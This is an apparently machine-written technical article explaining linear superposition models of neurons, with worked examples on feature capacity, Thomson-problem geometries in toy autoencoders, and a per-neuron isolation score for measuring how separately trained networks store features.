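# Superposition models of neurons and whether feature isolation can be measured in trained networks

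## Neurons, features and the linear superposition model

A superposition model of neurons is a mathematical description of how one layer of an artificial neural network holds information about its input. It treats the layer's activity as a sum of contributions from many features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". There may be more features than neurons. Researchers use such models in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes from the numbers inside it. Researchers can derive several numbers from these models for how well each feature is separated from the others, but it is an open question whether anyone can measure them in a network whose features are unknown.

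A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, researchers usually study the neurons in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) count each entry of the result as one neuron.

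Researchers typically study a neuron by running many inputs through the network and looking at the ones that activate it most. The neuron is easiest to interpret when those inputs share a single theme. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the color red or a dog snout. Some real neurons come close to this ideal, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1.

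Many neurons do not correspond to a single feature. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice". It also cites an attempt to describe neurons automatically, in which the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent. The rest do not all have several meanings, since some neurons have no recognizable pattern at all. Even a recognizable pattern is weak evidence that a neuron represents a feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent themes for random directions in activation space about as often as for trained neurons.

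A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. If dice and poetry both activate the same neuron, we cannot tell from its activation alone which of them the input contains. We may still be able to tell from the rest of the layer, because dice and poetry can affect other neurons differently. Determining how separately a layer stores two features therefore requires a model of activation patterns across many neurons.

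### Features as directions

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They prefer the last but concede that it is slightly circular. In the superposition model, a feature is simply any property of the input that the modeller chooses to represent by one variable, with a value on each input. All results derived from the model depend on that choice.

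Take a layer with two neurons and two features, dice and poetry. Let z_1 and z_2 be the values of the two features on some passage of text, each measured from its average and in units of its own standard deviation. Suppose that dice contributes along the feature direction w_1 = (3, 1) and poetry along w_2 = (1, 2). The model for the activation vector h, also measured from its average, is

h = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2.

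A passage with z_1 = 2 and z_2 = 0 gives h = (6, 2). A passage with z_1 = 0 and z_2 = 1 gives (1, 2), and one with z_1 = 2 and z_2 = 1 gives the sum, (7, 4). In the last case, dice contributes 6 of the first neuron's activation of 7, and poetry contributes 1.

With N neurons and A features the model reads

h = Σ_r z_r w_r, or for a single neuron j, h_j = Σ_r W_jr z_r,

where the sums run over all A features. The number W_jr is the loading of feature r on neuron j: how strongly the feature, scaled to unit variance, contributes to that neuron. The column w_r collects the loadings of feature r on all N neurons. In the example the loadings of dice are 3 and 1. If the two features are uncorrelated, the variance that each contributes to a neuron is the square of its loading, so dice accounts for 9 of the first neuron's 10 units of variance.

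A loading describes the net effect on a neuron of a property such as dice, which may have passed through dozens of layers and many nonlinear steps. Dravid and colleagues warn that their W_jr, which holds these loadings, is not a learned weight matrix of the MLP, since learned weights describe how a neuron combines the numbers arriving from the previous layer. The model is linear only in the last step, from feature values to activations. Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

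There are empirical and architectural reasons to expect even that last step to be linear. In some systems that represent words as vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. A neuron also first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a feature stored along a direction in one step, while a feature stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to extract. The resulting conjecture is that, for some list of interpretable properties, the activation vector approximately equals the sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the value of its property. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) gives its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis.

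### Why directions overlap, and what overlap costs

A space of N dimensions holds at most N mutually perpendicular directions; a plane, for example, holds two. If A exceeds N, at least one pair of feature directions must overlap, meaning their dot product is nonzero.

The amount of overlap has a floor. Give every direction length 1 and write all the dot products between them in a table with A rows and A columns. The diagonal consists of ones, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to A. At most N of the eigenvalues differ from zero, because the directions live in N dimensions. The sum of the squares of N numbers that add up to A is at least A²/N, and this sum equals the sum of all the squared entries of the table. Taking away the A ones on the diagonal leaves the bound that Shi and colleagues report:

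total squared overlap ≥ A(A − N)/N.

For any three unit vectors in a plane, the squared dot products between different vectors sum to at least 1.5, counting each pair in both orders. Vectors spaced 120 degrees apart reach this minimum, since each dot product is −½.

In high dimensions, the overlap between any two feature directions can be small. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound allows an average squared overlap as low as about 0.0009 per pair, which corresponds to a typical angle of 88 degrees. Elhage and colleagues cite a known mathematical result that the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. But the small overlaps add up. In the same example, each direction's squared overlaps with the other 9,999 sum to at least 9 on average, compared with its own squared length of 1.

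To see where this hurts, consider someone who wants to read the value of feature r from the layer. The simplest method is a linear readout: pick a direction v_r and take its dot product with h. The model also needs a term ξ for whatever part of the activation vector the listed features fail to explain. Shi and colleagues split the readout into three parts:

v_r · h = (v_r · w_r) z_r + Σ_{k≠r} (v_r · w_k) z_k + v_r · ξ.

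The first part is the signal, the second is interference from every other feature whose direction is not perpendicular to v_r, and the third is the residual. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, we can ignore the residual and read each feature along its own direction. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½, so the two absent features appear to have negative values. If all three are present with value 1, every readout is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0.

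Interference depends on the readout as well as on the features. In the dice and poetry example, the two directions are 45 degrees apart, so reading dice along w_1 also picks up a good deal of poetry. Reading along v = (0.4, −0.2) recovers dice without any poetry, because v · w_1 = 1 and v · w_2 = 0. With two features in two dimensions, such a direction exists whenever w_1 and w_2 are not parallel. Once features outnumber dimensions, no set of linear readouts can eliminate interference for every feature at once.

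One can also read feature r from a single neuron j by choosing v_r along that neuron's axis. The signal is then W_jr z_r, and the interference comes from the other features' loadings on neuron j. These choices lead to different isolation measures, which quantify how separate a feature is from the others. Feature capacity depends on the overlaps between feature directions. The isolation score compares signal with interference in the neuron that carries the feature most cleanly. A third approach measures how accurately some decoder, possibly a nonlinear one, can recover the feature's value.

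Superposition is the representation of features along overlapping directions, typically because there are more features than dimensions. Definitions differ slightly. Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation as being in superposition when the matrix of dot products between its directions is not invertible, which is always true when features outnumber dimensions. Prieto and colleagues require that every feature in a set overlap at least one other in the set, and that some decoder recover all of them to a stated accuracy. They state their definition for layers with fewer dimensions than features, but Shi and colleagues note that a small subset of the features in such a layer can also satisfy it. Two overlapping directions, such as those for dice and poetry, could then count as superposed even though a linear readout separates them perfectly.

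### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

It is tempting to treat a polysemantic neuron as proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues show with a small example why it is not. Start with two features that each have a neuron of their own, so that w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1). Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. They become w_1 = (0.71, 0.71) and w_2 = (−0.71, 0.71), and the two neurons carry

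h_1 = 0.71 (z_1 − z_2) and h_2 = 0.71 (z_1 + z_2).

Each feature now accounts for half of each neuron's variance. A researcher who looked at the inputs that most activate the second neuron would find both dice and poetry and would call the neuron polysemantic. Yet the dot product of the two feature directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, as it was before the rotation. No information is lost either, since 0.71 (h_1 + h_2) gives back z_1 and 0.71 (h_2 − h_1) gives back z_2. Rotating the directions together changes every loading but none of the overlaps, so polysemanticity, unlike superposition, depends on where the neuron axes lie.

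In some parts of a network, nothing prevents training from producing a code whose feature directions are rotated away from the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. Someone could apply any invertible linear map to these vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, which would change the coordinates entirely without changing what the model computes. In an MLP, the axes are special because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for layers that have one. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

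The forum post lists reasons why features may not align with individual neurons even when there are enough neurons. Training may settle on a good but imperfect solution, or the task may favor neurons that mix features. For example, a small network can learn to multiply two independent numbers x and y using neurons that respond to x + y and x − y, which look polysemantic to anyone who varies x and y one at a time. Shi and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed in stylized models that random initialization can assign several features to one neuron by chance, and that regularization or noise during training can keep them there even when every feature could have had its own dimension.

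It is unclear how much of this happens in large networks. The post offers no demonstration from a real model, though its author suspects that superposition causes a substantial part of the observed polysemanticity. Two years later, Shi and colleagues still find no measurement of how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

### The toy autoencoder

The clearest evidence that superposition occurs comes from networks small enough to inspect completely. Elhage and colleagues built an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. They used synthetic data because they had no ground truth for the features of real data. Each input is a list of A feature values, each of which is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance I_r, representing how much a real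 task would depend on it.

The hidden layer has N dimensions, fewer than A, and computes h = Wz, where z is the list of feature values and W a matrix that training adjusts. The columns of W are the feature directions. The output is

ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and b is a list of learned constants. The readout is tied, which means that it reuses the matrix W, transposed, instead of learning one of its own. Elhage and colleagues chose this so that there would be no ambiguity about which hidden direction belongs to which feature. Training minimizes the squared error (z_r − ẑ_r)², weighted by the importance I_r and summed over features and inputs.

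With five features, two hidden dimensions and dense data, the network represents the two most important features along perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five as a pentagon. Larger versions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, behave similarly.

Elhage and colleagues explain the pattern as a balance of two forces, which they first write down for a version without the ReLU. Up to details, its loss is

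Σ_r I_r (1 − |w_r|²)² + Σ_{r≠k} I_k (w_k · w_r)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second adds a penalty for every overlap between features, and in the linear version this penalty is so large that representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss. The ReLU reduces the penalty because, when a single feature is active, it sets negative interference on the others to zero.

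The experimenters can calculate every loading in this network because they generated the feature values and have the trained matrix W. They only need to rescale the entries of W, since the raw feature values do not have unit variance. At 90 percent sparsity, the standard deviation of a feature is about 0.18, so an entry of 1 in W corresponds to a loading of about 0.18. However, the hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so it has no privileged basis. Rotating all the columns of W together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so every reconstruction and the loss also stay the same. Two training runs can therefore produce the same overlaps with quite different loadings on the individual coordinates.

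In a trained language model, a researcher can record activation vectors on any text and read the learned weights, but has no list of the model's features or their values or directions. In the equation h = Σ_r z_r w_r, the activation vector h is therefore known, but everything on the right side is unknown. Shi and colleagues write in their discussion of definitions that applying the linear superposition model to such a network requires a hypothesis about which input properties the activations reflect, and then an estimate of the corresponding directions.

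### What the model assumes

Different authors attach different assumptions to the same equation. Five of them matter for measuring isolation:

- Linearity makes the contributions of features add up, so that a readout splits cleanly into signal, interference and residual.
- Fixed directions let one column of loadings describe a feature on every input.
- Sparsity keeps the number of features that interfere on any one input small.
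- Uncorrelated features let variances add, so that squared loadings measure shares of a neuron's activity.
- A noise floor, a fixed variance added to every neuron's readout, stands in for whatever the listed features leave out and keeps signal-to-interference ratios finite.

There is evidence that the first two are not exactly true. Shi and colleagues cite work on language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts occupy several dimensions. The forum post describes an experiment on InceptionV1 in which scaling up one layer's activations changed the network's label for an image from cougar to fire screen. If directions were fixed and the rest of the network read them linearly, scaling would not change the features' relative strengths.

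According to the post, requiring features to be sparse restricts what can count as one. In a large multilingual library, "this book is in English" is sparse, but "the language of this book" is not, because it has a value for every book. Elhage and colleagues build their experiments on the sparsity assumption. Dravid and colleagues' version of the model doesn't need it, because it uses only variances and a bell-curve approximation.

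The model depends most on its least realistic assumption, that features are uncorrelated. Dravid and colleagues adopt it for tractability. For the pair of features turned by 45 degrees, each neuron has variance 1 if dice and poetry are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, the second neuron's variance rises to 1.5 and the first neuron's falls to 0.5. The loadings are unchanged, so "half from each feature" is no longer a meaningful description of either neuron.

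When features are correlated, interference can even make the readout more accurate. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders like the one above on real text, using the presence or absence of each of 10,000 common words as the features. Words that tend to occur together ended up with directions that improve each other's reconstruction. For example, the presence of "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". In the readout formula, this contribution is still part of the second sum, which is the interference.

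## First view: isolation is a feature's share of the hidden dimensions

Some features in a layer can overlap more than others. One feature's direction may be perpendicular to all the others while dozens of features share the remaining dimensions. The first isolation measure gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of a dimension that it occupies. Elhage and colleagues introduced this measure under the name feature dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, called it feature capacity and worked out how training should divide it among features.

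### From angles to a signal-to-interference ratio

The capacity of feature r is

C_r = |w_r|⁴ / Σ_k (w_r · w_k)²,

where the sum runs over all A features, including r itself. The term for k = r is |w_r|⁴, so the denominator is at least as large as the numerator and C_r cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 when w_r is perpendicular to every other feature direction. If the layer does not represent the feature at all, w_r is zero and the formula is undefined, so Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0.

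Elhage and colleagues wrote

D_r = |w_r|² / Σ_k (ŵ_r · w_k)²,

where ŵ_r is w_r rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. Multiplying both by |w_r|² turns D_r into C_r, as Shi and colleagues show.

Capacity also predicts how well a simple readout works. Take uncorrelated features with unit variance, ignore the residual, and read feature r along its own direction, so that v_r = w_r in the readout formula. The signal then has variance |w_r|⁴, and the interference has variance Σ_{k≠r} (w_r · w_k)². Let SIR be the ratio of the first variance to the second. Dividing the top and bottom of C_r by the interference variance gives

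C_r = SIR / (1 + SIR).

Capacity is therefore the share of the readout's variance that comes from the feature itself. Scherlis and colleagues derive the same result in another form, in which C_r is the squared correlation between the feature's value and its readout. The best argument for the measure is that, under these assumptions, the "fraction of a dimension" is also the accuracy of a specific readout.

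Two perpendicular features in a plane don't overlap, so the formula gives each a capacity of 1. Two features in one dimension with directions 1 and −1, called an antipodal pair, each have capacity 1/(1 + 1) = ½, with signal and interference equally strong. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each vector is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the other two. The squared dot products are about 0.095 and 0.655, so the denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5 and the capacity is 2/5. The table adds three more shapes, the last of which is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

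| Arrangement | Dimensions | Features | Capacity of each | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal pair | 2 | 2 | 1 | no interference |
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Square antiprism | 3 | 8 | 3/8 | 3/5 |

Capacity depends only on dot products, so the two orthogonal features each keep a capacity of 1 when rotated by 45 degrees, even though both neurons are then polysemantic. For anyone who sees isolation as a property of the whole layer, this is an advantage over the isolation score, which depends on single neurons.

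### The capacity budget

In every row of the table, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, which is the largest sum possible. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the sum is at most the rank of W, the number of independent directions among its columns, and the rank is at most N.

The proof uses a space with one axis per feature. Let g_r be the vector that lists the dot products of w_r with all A feature directions. Its entry on axis r is |w_r|², and its squared length is the denominator of C_r, so C_r is the squared cosine of the angle between g_r and axis r. All the vectors g_r lie in a subspace whose dimension is the rank of W. The vector in that subspace closest in angle to axis r is the perpendicular projection of the unit vector along axis r. C_r is therefore at most the squared length of that projection. The squared lengths for all the axes add up to the dimension of the subspace,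 which is the rank of W.

In some arrangements, the features' capacities add up to less than the number of hidden dimensions. In the dice and poetry example, w_1 = (3, 1) and w_2 = (1, 2), so the squared lengths are 10 and 5 and the dot product is 5. Dice has capacity 100/125 = 0.8 and poetry has 25/50 = 0.5, which add up to only 1.3 of the two available dimensions. Yet a readout along (0.4, −0.2) recovers dice with no poetry in it, so dice's capacity is reduced by overlap that a better readout would avoid.

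Scherlis and colleagues knew this and proposed an alternative definition, equivalent to the squared length of the projection itself. Capacities defined this way always sum to exactly the rank of W, and dice and poetry get 1 each. They suggest, noting that nobody had checked the math, that this version corresponds to the best linear readout instead of the readout along w_r. That follows from the definitions when the features are uncorrelated with unit variance and there is no residual. The two versions agree whenever the original capacities use up the whole budget. Scherlis and colleagues left open which is more useful in realistic models.

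### What trained toy models do

In toy autoencoders, the features' shares usually add up to the number of hidden dimensions, or just under it. Elhage and colleagues observed this when features were packed efficiently. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) reports the same result for ordinary toy models and for models divided into several "experts", only some of which process a given input.

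Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They first estimated the average number of dimensions per represented feature by dividing the number of hidden dimensions by the total squared length of the feature directions, which roughly counts the features that the model represents. Surprisingly, as features became sparser, this average stayed near 1 and then near ½ over wide ranges instead of falling smoothly. At ½, the features were arranged in antipodal pairs.

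The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at the fractions in the table, and each cluster corresponded to a geometric shape. Several of the shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimize their energy. Less regular solutions split into simpler parts. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with one point above it and one below. The three features in the triangle each get 2/3 of a dimension and the two on the perpendicular axis each get 1/2, whereas an equal split would give all five 3/5.

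Changing the data can make capacities jump. In their smallest experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a model one dimension for two features and varied the sparsity of both and the importance of the second. Depending on those settings, the model left out the second feature, gave it the whole dimension or stored the two as an antipodal pair. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. Their theoretical explanation is that each solution has its own loss curve, and the best solution changes abruptly where two curves cross. In another experiment, five features in a plane formed a pentagon. As the researchers made one feature rarer, the pentagon at first only deformed. Once that feature was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the model stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two antipodal pairs. The rare feature's capacity fell to zero, and that of the others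 rose to ½.

Much of this may not carry over to larger networks. Elhage and colleagues call the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is at least partly peculiar to their toy model. Later work supports this. Chaudhari and colleagues reproduced the sharp boundaries in models with a single expert, but the boundaries disappeared as they added experts. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. As they widened the hidden layer, the fraction of represented features rose continuously until it reached 1.

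The narrow models in that study also show that a feature's importance and probability of being active don't always determine its capacity. All 10,000 features were equal in both, but the models represented some with directions of substantial length and the rest with directions of almost zero length. A feature could have a capacity near zero only because the model had learned to represent other, identical features instead.

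Capacity also doesn't depend on the sign of an overlap. Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Tom McGrath for a version of the two-feature model without the learned constants. When both features are dense and important, the best solution can give them the same direction, with w_1 and w_2 both near 0.71. Each feature then has capacity ½, as in an antipodal pair. But if only the first feature is active, with value 1, the antipodal model correctly outputs 1 and 0 after the ReLU. The aligned model outputs ½ for both features, so its output doesn't show which one is active.

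### Which features get a whole dimension

Scherlis and colleagues explain the allocation in economic terms. If total capacity is fixed, training should keep moving capacity to wherever a little more would reduce the loss most. At the optimum, every feature with a partial share has the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that level when its capacity reaches 1. It gets nothing if its marginal benefit is below that level even at zero capacity.

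To calculate the shares, they used a different toy model, which must compute something instead of reproducing its input. The correct output is y = Σ_r v_r z_r², where v_r is the importance of feature r. The network has only N neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up the results. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their fourth moment, or kurtosis, is κ. It equals 3 for a bell curve and grows as features become sparser. The expected loss is

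(κ − 1) Σ_r (|w_r|² − v_r)² + 2 Σ_{r≠k} (w_r · w_k)².

The second sum penalizes the network for responding to products of different features, which do not appear in the correct answer. The definition of capacity turns this sum into Σ_r |w_r|⁴ (1/C_r − 1), so all the interference affecting a feature enters the loss through its capacity. The marginal benefit of capacity is then 2|w_r|⁴/C_r². For κ above 3, the optimal share is

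C_r = (κ − 1)v_r / ((κ − 3)λ) − 2/(κ − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1, where λ is chosen so that the shares add up to N.

Suppose a model has two neurons and four features with importances 10, 4, 2 and 0.4. Let κ be 11, the kurtosis of a feature that is zero on about five inputs in six and otherwise uniformly distributed around zero. The shares add up to 2 when λ = 5, and they are then 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The marginal benefit is 50 for both features with partial shares. It is 200 for the most important feature, which already has a full dimension and can't get more. It is only 8 for the least important feature, so that feature gets no share.

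If κ is 3 or less, partial shares are never better than whole ones, and the N most important features each get a dimension. With the importances above, the first two features would be represented and the other two ignored. Sparsity thus encourages sharing because it produces diminishing returns, meaning that the first part of a dimension is more useful for representing a sparse feature than the last part.

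The general principle needs only two assumptions, that more capacity never increases the loss and that the network can realize every allocation within the budget. The exact shares depend much more on the model. Scherlis and colleagues compared their quadratic model with the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues and found regions of ignored, shared and dedicated features in both. But the autoencoder had a large region where capacity stayed near ½, while capacity in the quadratic model changed smoothly. Whenever the budget is fully used, the features divide into blocks that do not interfere with one another, and within each block a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its direction. The autoencoder tends to form many small blocks, such as antipodal pairs, while in the quadratic model all the features with partial shares belong to one large block.

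### How much overlap to expect by chance

A measured overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap the layer would have anyway. The pentagon reaches the lower bound on total squared overlap, A(A − N)/N: five features in two dimensions give 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, or 1.5 per feature. Dividing the bound by the number of ordered pairs, A(A − 1), gives the smallest possible average squared overlap that Guo and colleagues use in their theory:

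(A − N) / (N(A − 1)).

Random directions do almost as well in high dimensions. The N squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, so its squared dot product with any fixed unit vector averages 1/N. The minimum also approaches 1/N when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

With 16,000 features in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the lowest possible average squared overlap is 0.00124, compared with 0.00130 for random directions. A typical dot product between random directions is about 0.036, and each direction's largest overlap with any other is, on average, just under 0.15. The squared overlaps of one direction with all the others sum to about 20.8, so its capacity is 1/21.8, or 0.046. Over all the features, this adds up to about 733 of the 768 available dimensions, so random directions use more than 95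 percent of them without any training.

A total capacity close to N is weak evidence of efficient packing, because chance would produce it too. The same is true of an average capacity close to N/A, which depends only on how many features the researcher assumed. The informative observations are departures from the baseline, such as a feature with a capacity of 0.5 when 0.046 is expected by chance, or a group of directions that overlap far more than random ones would.

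Measured isolation also depends on the summary used. If 10 trillion random directions share 8,192 dimensions, the average largest overlap falls to about 0.08, so by that measure the features are better separated than the 16,000 in 768 dimensions. But each feature's capacity is less than a billionth. The largest overlap reflects only the nearest neighbor, while capacity adds up interference from every feature as if all were active on every input. When only a few dozen features are active at once, most of that interference is absent from any single input.

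### What a researcher has to know first

Calculating capacity requires feature directions, which nobody knows for a trained language model. Researchers have instead used the vectors assigned to words, or directions from a learned dictionary, but each choice adds an assumption about what the features are.

An incomplete list of directions makes features look more isolated than they are. If a researcher has found only two neighboring features of a pentagon, the formula gives each a capacity of 1/1.095, or 0.91, when the true value is 0.4.

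There is a partial remedy. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, rewrite the denominator of capacity using the matrix WWᵀ, which has one row and one column per neuron. If features are uncorrelated with unit variance and there is no residual, this matrix is the covariance matrix of the activations, which anyone can estimate by running the network on enough inputs. It then follows from the definitions that

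C_r = |w_r|² / (variance of the activations along w_r).

For dice, this gives 10/12.5 = 0.8, as before. So one can in principle calculate a single feature's capacity without identifying any of the others, provided that its direction and length are known and it is uncorrelated with the rest.

But the formula doesn't determine whether dice was the right feature to measure. Elhage and colleagues have a strong intuition that "cat" and "car" are features while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are only mixtures. We can replace dice and poetry with their sum and difference, each divided by √2 to keep unit variance. The new features are also uncorrelated, and they reproduce every activation vector exactly. Their directions are (2.83, 2.12) and (1.41, −0.71), and their capacities are 0.96 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.5, although the network has not changed.

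Another problem is that capacity ignores correlations between features. Elhage and colleagues trained a model on two sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The features in each set were either all active or all inactive. The model represented each set along ten nearly perpendicular directions. If the directions were exactly perpendicular, every feature would have capacity ½, because its squared overlaps with the other set's features would sum to 1. Yet when only one set is active, its features do not interfere with each other. Features in an antipodal pair also have capacity ½, but they cancel when they are equally active.

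### Training examples in place of features

Researchers do know a network's training examples, which the network may have stored. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) applies the dimensionality formula to these examples. It replaces each feature direction w_r with the hidden vector h that the network produces for one training example, and sums over examples instead of features.

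One experiment trained the toy autoencoder with 10,000 features and two hidden dimensions on datasets of different sizes. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999, and every input was scaled to length 1. On small datasets, the feature directions looked disordered and the feature dimensionalities were small, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, and each example had dimensionality 2/T. The network had memorized the examples instead of learning the features.

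On large datasets, five features formed a pentagon and the network barely represented the rest. Each of those five had a dimensionality noticeably below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues attribute the gap to the other 9,995 features, whose tiny overlaps add up in the denominator. Between the two regimes, the geometry was messy, and the error on new inputs rose with more training data before falling again, a pattern known as double descent.

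Two outside researchers replicated the main result. One, Adam Jermyn, found the same three regimes but saw the pentagon appear at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also varied the sparsity and found that models with two hidden dimensions began to learn features once each feature had appeared in the data roughly ten times. The pattern was less clean with more hidden dimensions.

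In a comment on the study, Chris Olah tried the idea on a slightly more realistic network, a handwritten-digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons. He expected a memorized example to activate some ordinary features as well, so he searched for the readout direction that gave each example the highest dimensionality. This is mathematically the alternative capacity of Scherlis and colleagues, with examples in place of features. Most examples had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorized them, but called the evidence far from conclusive. An unusual digit could also score highly without being memorized, if its activation vector points in a direction that few other examples share.

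## Second view: isolation is signal against interference in one neuron

The isolation score indicates whether a feature has a neuron to itself, because it is computed from only the neuron that carries the feature most cleanly. Capacity doesn't provide this information, since it treats every direction in activation space alike. Dravid and colleagues derived the isolation score to explain why some neurons recur in independently trained models.

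### From activations to a score

The derivation starts from h = Σ_r z̃_r u_r, where z̃_r is the raw value of feature r minus its average over the data, and u_r is a direction of length 1. Some features vary much more than others, so Dravid and colleagues divide each z̃_r by its standard deviation g_r and multiply u_r by g_r. With z_r = z̃_r/g_r and w_r = g_r u_r, the model has its usual form, h_j = Σ_r W_jr z_r. The squared loadings of feature r, summed over all N neurons, equal g_r², which is the variance the feature contributes to the whole layer.

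The next step is to ignore all covariances between features, so that the variance of neuron j is the sum of its squared loadings. Dravid and colleagues then add the noise floor σ², which they assume to be the same for all neurons and for networks of every size. For someone who wants to read feature r from neuron j, W_jr² is the signal, and everything else is noise or interference. Their ratio is

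s_jr = W_jr² / (σ² + Σ_{k≠r} W_jk²).

The isolation score s_r is the largest of these ratios over all N neurons.

In the dice and poetry example, the loadings are (3, 1) for dice and (1, 2) for poetry. With a noise floor of 0.1, dice has a ratio of 9/1.1 = 8.2 in the first neuron and 1/4.1 = 0.24 in the second, so its isolation score is 8.2. Poetry has ratios of 1/9.1 = 0.11 in the first and 4/1.1 = 3.6 in the second, so its score is 3.6.

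### Why a score above 1 means a separate neuron

The score also determines how much of a feature one can recover. The covariance between z_r and the readout of neuron j is W_jr, because no other term in the readout contains z_r. The squared correlation between them is therefore

W_jr² / (σ² + Σ_k W_jk²) = s_jr / (1 + s_jr).

This is the fraction of the feature's variance that the best linear estimate recovers from that neuron. It is 0.89 for dice and 0.78 for poetry.

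The same fraction is the feature's share of the variance of the readout. A score above 1 means a share above one half, and two features cannot both account for more than half of the same variance. Suppose features r and k both had ratios above 1 in neuron j. Then W_jr² would exceed σ² plus all the other squared loadings, including W_jk², and W_jk² would likewise exceed W_jr², which is a contradiction. Every feature with a score above 1 therefore has its own neuron, so a layer has at most N such features.

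A feature can be the only one that loads strongly on a neuron and still have a low ratio of signal to interference. For example, if it supplies 40 percent of the neuron's variance and six other features supply 10 percent each, its ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67.

The formula s/(1 + s) has the same form as the one for capacity, but it applies to a readout along a neuron's axis instead of the feature's own direction. Either readout can be better. Along their own directions, dice and poetry have recoverable fractions of 0.8 and 0.5 even without a noise floor, which are lower than the fractions recoverable from the single neurons. But if a hundred perpendicular features are spread evenly over a hundred neurons, each feature has a capacity of 1 and an isolation score of at most 1/99.

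### The rotated pair

The two measures give different results even in the simplest case of polysemanticity without superposition. Two features with w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1) each have a neuron to themselves, so with the noise floor still at 0.1, each scores 1/0.1 = 10. After a rotation by 45 degrees, every squared loading is 0.5, and each score falls to 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.83. The fraction that one can read from the best neuron falls from 0.91 to 0.45. A rotation of only 20 degrees reduces the scores to about 4. Both capacities remain at 1 throughout.

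Whether anything has been lost depends on whether neurons are meaningful units. One argument that they are is based on the architecture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) counts neurons as meaningful only in a privileged basis, which an MLP has. Rotating the activations before the nonlinear function would change what the layer computes. On this view, the rotated pair is less isolated, since neither neuron now represents dice.

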